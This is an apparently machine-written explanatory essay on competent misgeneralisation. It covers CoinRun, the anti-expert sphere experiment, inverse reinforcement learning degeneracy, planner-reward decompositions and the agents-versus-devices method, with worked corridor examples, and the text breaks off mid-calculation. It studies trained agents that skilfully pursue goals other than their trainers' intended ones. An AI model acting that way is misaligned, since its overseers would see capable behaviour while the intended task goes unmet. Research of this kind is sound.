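# Competent misgeneralisation: measuring a learner's competence without knowing its goal

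## Two ways a learner can fail in a new situation

Competent misgeneralisation is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays skilful but does the wrong thing in a situation unlike those it was trained in. Researchers contrast it with capability misgeneralisation, in which the system no longer does anything well. A low score on the task the system's trainers intended does little to distinguish the two failures.

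Most work on the subject comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The feedback comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and adjusts it to collect more reward in the situations the trainers provide. Those situations never cover everything the system will meet afterwards. The difference between the training situations and the later ones is called distribution shift.

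### CoinRun and the stuck agent

The best-known example comes from a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which also ends the episode. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents (systems that act) on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to the end wall. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies, cleared the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they often missed the coin on the way.

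The reward function correctly specified the intended goal, meaning what the trainers wanted the system to achieve. That goal was to get the coin, and the agent earned reward only for getting it. But in the training levels "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same actions, so the reward did not favour one over the other. At test, the agent's behaviour fitted "go right". That is its behavioural goal, the goal it appears to pursue, whether or not anything inside the network represents it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses this example to show that training on a perfectly specified goal can produce a system with a different one.

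The coin may have kept some influence on the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. They calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and tested their agent with the coin visible and with it hidden. The agent earned nearly the same reward in both cases, which suggests that it collected the coin only by accident. Both groups also found that the failure is easy to reduce once somebody knows about it. In the original experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels brought a large improvement.

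The clearest contrast between the two kinds of failure is in the same paper by Shah and colleagues, where one trained agent shows both. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It gains reward when it visits a correct sphere and loses reward when it visits a wrong one. The order changes from episode to episode and the agent does not know it at the start, but during training a scripted partner often visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow the partner.

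When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralisation. When they left the view alone and swapped the partner for an "anti-expert", which always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and repeatedly incurred penalties. The agent's inputs included its past reward, so in principle it had the information to notice the mistake. It could still navigate, but it used that ability for the wrong end. Because an observer can identify that end as following the partner, this instance of competent misgeneralisation is also called goal misgeneralisation, a narrower term.

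Langosco and colleagues also apply the phrase "competent misgeneralization" to supervised learning, where a system learns to label examples rather than to act. A classifier that depends on an unreliable feature can do well on familiar data and badly on new data, even though it still detects that feature as well as before. Shah and colleagues collect medical examples. One algorithm for skin lesions, which can be described as a good ruler detector, was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. A system for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays diagnosed it more often in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

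It is less clear than in CoinRun that this description applies. Langosco and colleagues concede that capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. They point to the unsettled question of whether adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) exploit a defect in the classifier or a real regularity that it has learned. They argue that the two are easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to a reward function.

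### Robust capability and robust alignment

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) made this distinction before these experiments. People usually describe how well a system copes with new situations by a single number, the drop in its performance on the training objective. Mikulik proposed two axes instead: the robustness of the system's capabilities, and the robustness of its alignment, meaning the match between the objective it pursues and the one it was meant to pursue.

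More robustness is always better on a single scale, but it may not be when capability and alignment are separate axes. If alignment holds up in the new situation, every gain in robust capability is welcome. If it does not, a gain in capability makes the system better at the wrong thing, and Mikulik suggests that for some systems total confusion would be preferable. He also acknowledged that while the single number is easy to compute, neither of the two axes had an obvious connection to anything measurable.

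The first practical reason to separate the two failures is that they can differ in how much harm they do. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but one that capably pursues an incorrect goal can, as Langosco and colleagues put it, use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The sphere world shows this on a small scale. According to Shah and colleagues, an agent that does nothing or acts at random there usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while one that competently follows the anti-expert ends well below zero.

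The two failures also have different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen next and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better prediction will probably reduce capability misgeneralisation. But it does harm if the scoring part has a systematic bias, because the agent then plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* similarly suggested that capability failures might go away as systems grow, while alignment failures might get worse.

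The remedy for a wrong goal is training in situations where the wrong goal and the right one require different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this with a mouse in a maze whose cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Ordinary training aims for a high average reward and stops when the policy comes close enough to the best average. They prove that a policy that always heads for the corner can pass as good enough if the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, with total reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't show that this will happen, and the 2% result in CoinRun suggests that real training may do better.

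Their alternative has an adversary choose the mazes. For each policy, it looks for mazes with a large regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy gets. If the mouse seeks the corner, the adversary keeps placing the cheese elsewhere until corner-seeking no longer brings reward. In the idealised case, this provably rules out the failure within the space of mazes available for training. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type did better than ordinary training but did not always succeed. The approach also assumes that the reward function remains reliable in the unusual situations the adversary finds.

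*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accepts the distinction in principle but observes that the two failures are often hard to tell apart, and that in real settings a wrong goal may often come with capability failure, in which case people are unlikely to deploy the system at all. The point has some force because the clean examples are not a fair sample. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs to show competent pursuit of a wrong goal, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

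Brown and Young (2026) conducted a broader survey, though still of toy agents, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes, some with one target and some with two targets in succession. They then put each agent into mazes that held two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents had not been trained on how to make this choice. For 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting, a single preference score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Guessing would be right for about half. So behaviour in unfamiliar situations can be quite orderly across many agents, without hand-picking, at least in mazes. However, the figure only measures which object an agent reached, and an agent with consistent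 preferences could still navigate clumsily.

### Filan's question

Langosco and colleagues told the two failures apart in CoinRun by counting an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. They counted capability failures on levels like those in training, where the coin was typically at the end and success at the intended goal still measured skill. They counted goal misgeneralisation on the new levels, where they treated reaching the end as the sign of skill instead. That was reasonable, because anyone who watches the videos can see where the agent is heading, but it depends on someone having guessed the behavioural goal first.

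Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, ran into this problem when he proposed that somebody study competent misgeneralisation empirically, to gather examples and perhaps develop a theory. He asked how to measure competence without reference to a goal. Competence ordinarily means being good at something, and in a suspected case of competent misgeneralisation nobody is sure what that something is.

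These examples show that a measure of competence must give a low score to the agent with the flipped view and to an agent that acts at random. It must give a high score to the CoinRun agent and to the agent that follows the anti-expert, although both did badly at what their trainers intended. It also cannot be based on the intended goal, because competence would then be measured by reward at test, which in the sphere world would rank the skilful follower below an agent that stands still.

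An agent that does what its trainers wanted is also competent, so it should score high too. A measure of competence therefore can't identify the bad cases by itself. We also need the reward at test, because the cases of interest combine high competence with low reward. This is Mikulik's picture again, in which we still need a way to measure capability.

The ban on using the intended goal still lets an observer make assumptions about which goals are possible or how skilful agents behave, as the existing definitions do. For instance, the formal definition by Langosco and colleagues is based on a whole set of candidate goals, and the one by Shah and colleagues is based on what a model could do after a little tuning.

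### A corridor of five cells

A very small example lets us check any proposed measure by hand. The learner is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 1 and makes four moves, each of them left, stay or right. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. One cell contains a coin, and the learner earns 1 for every move that ends there. The coin does not disappear, so the learner can stay on it and keep earning.

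In training, the coin was in cell 5. Reaching it took all four moves, so no policy could earn more than 1. At test, the coin is in cell 2, one step from the start, and a policy can earn up to 4.

The simple policies "always go right" and "go to the coin" would both have scored perfectly in training. We can compare their behaviour at test with that of two broken learners, which we imagine reached cell 5 reliably before the change. One is now stuck in cell 1, much as the agent with the flipped view got stuck near the top of its map. The other chooses left, stay or right at random with equal probability at each step.

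| Learner | Cell after each move at test | Reward at test, coin in cell 2 (maximum 4) | Reward for the same policy, coin in cell 5 (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Jammed in cell 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves at random | varies | 1.32 on average | 0.01 on average |
| Seeks the coin | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 1 |

The random learner's average score at test is the sum of its chances of being in cell 2 after each move. These chances are 1/3 after each of the first three moves and 26/81 after the fourth, so the average is 107/81, or about 1.32. The learner that always goes right earns less, a single point. It earns that point by accident, because cell 2 is on the way to cell 5, just as the CoinRun agent ran into coins by accident.

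Random movement therefore earns more test reward than a policy that crosses the corridor without a wasted step. The random learner reaches cell 5 in only one episode out of 81, because it has to choose "right" four times in a row. That improbability is not a measure of skill, because the random learner is equally unlikely to choose "left" four times in a row, and a learner that does so spends the whole episode pushing against a wall.

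## Why behaviour alone does not separate competence from goal

A learner that stays in cell 1 for the whole episode never collects the coin, but no other learner could spend more time in cell 1. Likewise, every policy, however clumsy, is optimal under at least one reward function. Doing well under some reward function is therefore not evidence of skill.

### A reward function for every policy

If every state has the same reward, such as zero, all policies collect the same total, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) encountered this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They assumed that the observed policy was optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it so.

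In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh states Ng and Russell's condition in terms of the value of a state, meaning the reward the policy collects, on average, from that state onward. In every state, the policy's action must lead to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If the reward is zero everywhere, all values are zero and every policy meets the condition. More generally, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy.

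A reward function can also be built to fit a chosen policy. It gives 1 whenever a learner takes the action that the policy would take in that state, and 0 otherwise. The chosen policy then earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around, which also maximises something.

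A policy that acts at random takes different actions in the same state, so it is optimal only if those actions are all equally good, which a constant reward guarantees. But an observer usually has recordings of a few episodes instead of the whole policy, and for any recording there is a reward for making exactly those moves at exactly those times.

In the corridor, a goal such as "be in cell 3" gives the learner 1 point for every move that ends in the named cell. The jammed learner earns the maximum of 4 points on "be in cell 1", and the learner that always goes right earns the maximum of 1 point on "be in cell 5". If we score each learner against the goal that fits it best, both get full marks, even though the jammed learner should score low.

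Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the reward functions that fit the observed policy, one that separates it as far as possible from worse policies. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) proposes a version that maximises the gap in reward between the expert's policy and a poor one, such as one that acts at random. This excludes the constant reward, which makes the gap zero.

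The method does not expose the jammed learner, though. Among the five cell goals, that learner's widest gap over the random learner is at "be in cell 1", where it earns 4 and the random learner averages 173/81, or about 2.14. The skilful learner, which always goes right, has its widest gap at "be in cell 5", where it earns 1 and the random learner averages 1/81. The jammed learner therefore beats chance by 1.86 points and the skilful one by 0.99. Dividing each gap by the maximum for its goal reverses the order, to 0.47 and 0.99, but the jammed learner still looks much better than chance. This is not a flaw in the method, which starts from behaviour that somebody already takes to be good.

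### Varying the start

So far both learners have started in cell 1. Suppose an observer now starts them in each of the five cells in turn, and that the fault that keeps the jammed learner in cell 1 would also keep it in any other cell where it started.

| Start | Jammed learner: cells visited | Cell goal with full marks | Right-going learner: cells visited | Cell goal with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
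| Cell 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Cell 1 (4 of 4) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Cell 5 (1 of 1) |
| Cell 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Cell 2 (4 of 4) | 3, 4, 5, 5 | Cell 5 (2 of 2) |
| Cell 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Cell 3 (4 of 4) | 4, 5, 5, 5 | Cell 5 (3 of 3) |
| Cell 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Cell 4 (4 of 4) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Cell 5 (4 of 4) |
| Cell 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Cell 5 (4 of 4) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Cell 5 (4 of 4) |

The jammed learner's apparent goal changes with its starting cell, while the right-going learner's is always cell 5. If we require one goal for all five episodes, the right-going learner earns all 14 possible points for "be in cell 5". The jammed learner earns 4 points whichever cell we choose. Any policy could earn at most 14 points for an end cell and 17 or 18 for the others, so the jammed learner's best score is 4/14, or 29%.

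The random learner also scores 29% at best. If it starts once in each cell, then after each move it is in any given cell once, on average, across the five episodes, so over four moves it averages 4 points for every cell goal. The learner that seeks the coin in cell 2 gets 17 out of 17. The test therefore ranks the four learners as a measure of competence should, without referring to the coin. It can also correct a diagnosis, because if the "jammed" learner had walked back to cell 1 from every start, it would have scored 14 out of 14 and we should have stopped calling it jammed.

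The test assumes that the learner's goal is to be in a particular cell. If we add "stay where you started" to the list of goals, the jammed learner gets full marks in all five episodes, and a learner that stayed put deliberately would behave the same way. The test also assumes that a learner has the same goal at every start. The new starts are themselves a distribution shift, because the learner always began in cell 1 during training. A skilful learner could fail when started in cell 3 for reasons unrelated to how it behaves when started in cell 1.

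A pass also shows less than it may seem to. A marble in a corridor that slopes to the right would get 14 out of 14 too. The test detects that a system ends up in the same place from different starting points. Whether that is enough to count as competence is a separate decision.

Work on inverse reinforcement learning uses the same idea more generally. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows why one environment is not enough. In a simulated problem with ten states and five actions, inference from complete information about one optimal policy found a reward function that reproduced the policy closely but differed from the true one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat some of the ambiguity as superficial. Adding a constant to a reward function, for example, does not change which policy is best. They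 show that observing behaviour in several well-chosen environments can remove the rest of the ambiguity.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if two environments do not meet a certain condition, some reward function fits the experts' behaviour in both but produces a poor policy in a third.

This work assumes that the observed system is good at pursuing its reward. Someone testing whether a learner is competent cannot assume this.

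### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We would normally say the student wanted to finish on time but planned badly. Someone who assumed the student planned well would have to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that what we infer about someone's wants depends on what we assume about how they plan.

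Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this dependence by describing an agent as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its mistakes. A pair fits an observed policy if the planner produces that policy when given the reward function.

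For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. To prove this, choose the planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Without some assumption about the planner, the behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Three pairs fit every policy and are plainly unhelpful, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For the jammed learner, which chooses "stay" in every cell, they look like this:

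| Planner | Reward function | Shortfall from the best possible | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for staying, 0 for moving | None | Full |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for staying, 0 for moving | 1 at every step | Perverse |
| Stays, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | None | None |

The same behaviour can come from a perfect maximiser, from a perfect minimiser that does as badly as possible at every step, or from an indifferent planner that pays no attention to reward. The shortfall, or regret, is zero for both the maximiser and the indifferent planner, so it cannot distinguish them. If the reward were different, the maximiser would change its behaviour and the indifferent planner would not. An observer cannot see this difference, because the learner only ever acts on the reward function it has, if it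 has one.

More observation would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the policy's action in every state, so the observer would learn nothing new by starting the jammed learner in other cells. The varied-start test worked because we had decided in advance to consider only goals about cells, and to expect a competent learner to do well at one of them.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

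When many explanations fit the same data, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the explanation. If a pair fits a policy, a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs can be described by the policy plus a few symbols, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

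Suppose a sensible person would explain the behaviour with a particular planner and reward function. Reversing the signs of both also adds almost no complexity. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, but the agent now appears to want the opposite.

These results assume a programming language in which such small operations are short, since a language could always be designed to encode the favoured pair as a single symbol. Under that assumption, they are hard to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising slow programs does not fix the method, although for two of the three pairs this requires an extra assumption about the planner's input. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not work either, because zero is as simple as a reward function gets and "take the highest immediate reward" is a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be about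 equally complex would exclude the three pairs but allow mixtures of them, such as an agent that is indifferent in half of the states and a perfect maximiser in the rest.

However, an explanation can be among the simplest without being simpler than the right one. If an explanation's weight halves with every extra bit of length, 20 extra bits reduce it about a millionfold. So a strict preference for simplicity could still find the sensible pair if that pair happened to be the shortest way to write the policy down.

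Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for human beings, the sensible pair of wants and way of planning is not the shortest description of behaviour. They argue that this pair has to specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational. Their argument shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but it doesn't prove the conjecture, because human behaviour is complicated too and the sensible pair might still be its most compact description. The argument is also weaker for a small trained agent, which doesn't have so many biases. "Maximise time in cell 5" and "always go right" are both so short that simplicity hardly favours either.

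### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not get from observation, and they suggest looking for the smallest set of assumptions that would make these judgements possible.

We can make one such assumption with almost no loss by defining a goal as what a system moves towards. This rules out the perfect minimiser. It takes away none of our ability to predict behaviour, because a minimiser of the negated reward always acts exactly like a maximiser of the original one. The indifferent planner and the made-to-measure reward are still possible.

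Stronger assumptions can come from what we know about how the system plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested some of these on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. Some agents were optimal, and others had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each type also had a version with random noise. A neural network had to learn both how an agent planned and which squares it valued, on the assumption that the agent planned the same way in every grid. The researchers then planned optimally for the inferred reward and calculated what share of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

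The average was 86% when the network started as an imitation of an optimal planner and was then adjusted, and about 3% without that starting point. Yet in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the network without it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, against 64% for the network that had inferred the reward well. A model can therefore predict behaviour better, even in new surroundings, while being almost useless as an account of the agent's goal.

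An assumption about the planner can therefore help a great deal in inferring the goal, but it has to be roughly right. When the researchers modelled the agent as perfectly optimal and it was in fact noisy but otherwise rational, the score fell to 8.5%. The experiments were simple simulations, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues acknowledge, and real people would be harder to model.

A more basic difficulty for measuring competence is that the inference relied on assuming the agent is close to optimal, which is what we are trying to find out. Assuming that an agent plans the same way everywhere has a similar defect, because in capability misgeneralisation the learner stops planning as it did before. Instead of assuming near-optimality, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues also tried giving the network some tasks with known rewards, from which it could learn how the agent plans, and the average rose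 to 89%. Trainers similarly know the training reward and can see how well the learner did at it, but that only measures its skill before the shift.

A milder approach assumes the general kind of planner but leaves one feature unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) does this with foresight, the weight an agent gives to later rewards. In the domains designed for the experiments, only the true degrees of foresight were compatible with the behaviour. But in a toy domain with only two expert policies, some reward function reproduced the behaviour for every combination of assumed degrees of foresight, and about 40% of those reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. Enough varied behaviour can identify the unknown feature if the rest of the assumed planner is correct.

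Evidence may also come from inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who calls a confident opponent. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is likely to win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, but we could tell them apart by examining the step-by-step procedure that produced it, provided we knew that a quantity labelled "estimate from the cards" really was one. The numbers inside a trained network have no labels, so somebody has to establish what they represent.

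The remaining option is to restrict the goals. How far we must restrict them depends on what we want to know. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data, and points out that this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. Here we want a competence score. For the right-going learner, "be in cell 5" and "move right whenever you can" both give full marks, so we need not choose between them. For the jammed learner, "be in cell 1" gives at most 29% across the five starts and "stay where you started" gives 100%, so the score depends on whether we admit the second goal.

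Requiring one goal to fit a learner's behaviour both before and after the shift does not by itself separate the right-going learner from the jammed one. "Be in cell 5" fits the right-going learner in both periods, while "stay where you started" does not fit the jammed learner, because it reliably crossed the corridor in training, when the coin was in cell 5. But "go to cell 5 if the coin is there, and otherwise stay where you started" fits everything the jammed learner has ever done. That goal looks contrived, and we might exclude it with a rule against goals that change with the position of the coin, but the same rule would exclude "go to the coin".

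## Inferring a goal and scoring the learner against it

Once an observer has decided which goals to consider, an obvious way to measure competence is to infer the behavioural goal from what the learner does in the new situation, then check how well the learner achieves that goal.

Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, turned this into a definition by calling an agent capability robust if it "performs well on its behavioral objective" even outside its training distribution. The behavioural objective, or behavioural goal, is whatever "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover from unlimited data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the same idea, describing an agent that misgeneralises as "robustly capable" with respect to a utility function (a score for outcomes) other than the training one.

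One reader of Hubinger's definitions complained that it is unclear what counts as performing "well" and what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be. The second complaint is more serious, because inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumed planner. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the usual choices as a perfect optimiser and two kinds of noisy optimiser. If we assume a perfect optimiser, every learner performs perfectly on its behavioural goal, so nothing counts as a capability failure.

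A commenter on *2-D Robustness* gives the example of robots that plan by searching through possible movements. The search often fails to find a good plan in a new setting, and an observer who assumed it had succeeded would mistakenly infer that the robot had the wrong goal.

In another comment on *2-D Robustness*, William_S adds a step that partly deals with this. The evaluator infers a reward from the original system's behaviour after the shift, trains a new system until it earns as much of that reward as the original did, and counts the training steps. The more steps the new system needs, the more capable the original was.

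The corridor shows why the extra step helps. The goal that best fits the jammed learner is "be in cell 1". A new learner that begins by moving at random earns its first point for that goal on its first move two times out of three, but it reaches cell 5 in only one episode out of 81. Counting training steps would therefore correctly rate the jammed learner lower. However, the count also depends on the training algorithm, and some rewards, such as one for an arbitrary sequence of moves, are hard to find even though earning them requires no skill.

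Researchers who work with trained networks usually guess the behavioural goal and then check it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues named a wrong goal for each of their environments in advance, such as reaching the top-left corner of the maze. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, mice with ordinary training earned little of the intended reward but a lot of the corner reward, which showed that they could still navigate. This is a good test if the guess is right, which was easy here because the researchers had built the mazes around that mistake.

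Langosco and colleagues made the end wall in CoinRun permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to go right or to go to the end wall. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

Their keys-and-chests game is less clear-cut. The agent earns reward for opening chests, which requires keys, and it trained in levels where chests outnumbered keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show the keys it is already carrying. This behaviour is incompetent if the agent's goal is to collect keys, but it is the best the agent can do if its goal is to approach anything that looks like a key.

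### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a goal space, meaning a set of possible goals with a prior weight on each, instead of choosing one goal. They ask whether the goal space predicts a system's behaviour better than descriptions that don't mention goals.

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished strategies, or stances, for explaining a system. In the physical stance, we predict what it will do from its construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires. We can take either stance towards anything, but one is often more useful. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when the room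 is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without looking ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of this network than the mechanical one, which is a huge list of numbers.

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into two sets of predictions. The first set comes from devices, which are rules that give a probability for each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. In their experiments, the system moves up, down, left or right through a small walled grid containing four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its last move. This gives 24 possible situations, and so about 280 trillion fixed rules. The method also allows a device to deviate from its rule at random.

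For agents, the goal space is the four balloons, weighted equally. For each balloon, the method works out the best moves from every square. It then assumes that the agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where ε is the agent's error rate. If several moves are equally good, they share the probability. This is the planner, as defined in the previous section.

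The error rate is unknown, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose a path has T moves, n of them are best for a given goal, and each step offers A possible moves of which exactly one is best. The average probability of the path is then

1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, n) × 1/(A − 1)^(T − n),

where C(T, n) is the number of ways to choose n moves out of T. Averaging this over the goals gives the probability of the path if the system is an agent. A similar average over the devices gives its probability if the system is a device. Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, turns the two into a verdict:

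P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Averaging over the goals prevents us from inventing a goal to fit the behaviour, because each goal has to be in the goal space beforehand. If there are a hundred equally weighted goals, one that fits perfectly adds only a hundredth of the behaviour's probability under that goal to the average.

The set of possible devices needs limits too. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version in which the devices are all possible computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so describing a system as an agent can outscore describing it as a device by at most a fixed amount, set by the length of the planner's code. They suggest penalising slow programs to weaken this effect.

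They then made the system follow various paths. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better prediction. A difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
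| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

These verdicts are sensible. Circling is easy to predict from the last move and hard to predict from any of the balloons. The method also classified a system that follows walls as a device, although someone watching might say it wanted to avoid them. In the random case, both descriptions do worse than guessing each of the four moves with probability 1/4, which would give 138.6. So "device" can mean that a system follows a simple habit, or that neither description explains it.

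### The definition and test by Langosco and colleagues

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition on this method. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and if, on average over the paths it takes there,

P(path | agent) > P(path | device).

Only the first condition uses the intended goal. Bayes' rule also gives each candidate behavioural goal a weight.

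The definition does not specify the planner. In one popular choice, a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Another option is to train a learner on each candidate goal and record what it does, which would be more realistic but is intractable in practice. Langosco and colleagues used the error-rate model for their test.

The test used a 20 by 20 grid of squares. The researchers fixed a start square and a goal square to represent the training situation, and generated four types of path. Each path began at a new random square. The goal space contained every accessible square, plus "wherever the goal is this time", all with equal weight. The only input to a device was the type of square it faced. The numbers are again negative logarithms.

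| Type of path | How the researchers generated it | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest path to the original goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Goal moved; shortest path to its old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps, but on meeting the old route from start to goal, follow it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
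| Robust | Goal moved; shortest path to its new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralising policy goes to the wrong place but gets the same high score as the robust one, and the capability failure gets a low score, as they should on a measure of competence.

But Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths by hand instead of taking them from trained networks. A shortest path is the easiest case for a model that expects agents to make few mistakes, and random movement is close to the opposite extreme. A trained network that has lost some of its skill could be anywhere in between. The researchers describe the capability failure as a policy that gets stuck, but they simulated it as a random walk, so the test did not include a learner that stays in one place. The test therefore shows whether the formula works as intended on clear cases, but provides little evidence about how well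 the formula would diagnose the CoinRun agent.

The earlier experiments have the same limitation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

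### The calculation in the corridor

We can do the whole calculation by hand for the corridor. The goal space is the five cells, each with weight 1/5. An agent takes its best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. The best move is a step towards the goal cell or, once there, a move that keeps the learner in it. If the goal is an end cell and the learner is in it, staying and pushing against the wall are equally good, so each gets probability 0.45 and the remaining move gets 0.1. We start with a single device, which chooses among left, stay and right at random.

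The learner that always goes right makes the move "right" four times, starting from cell 1:

| Goal | Best moves among the four | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Be in cell 5 | 4 | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 |
| Be in cell 4 | 3 | 0.9³ × 0.05 = 0.0365 |
| Be in cell 3 | 2 | 0.9² × 0.05² = 0.0020 |
| Be in cell 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.0001 |
| Be in cell 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.05³ = 0.00001 |

The probability of the path, averaged over the five goals, is about 0.139. The random device produces the same path with probability 1/81, or 0.0123. With equal priors, the probability that the learner is an agent is 0.139 / (0.139 + 0.0123), or 0.92. The calculation does not use the coin's position.

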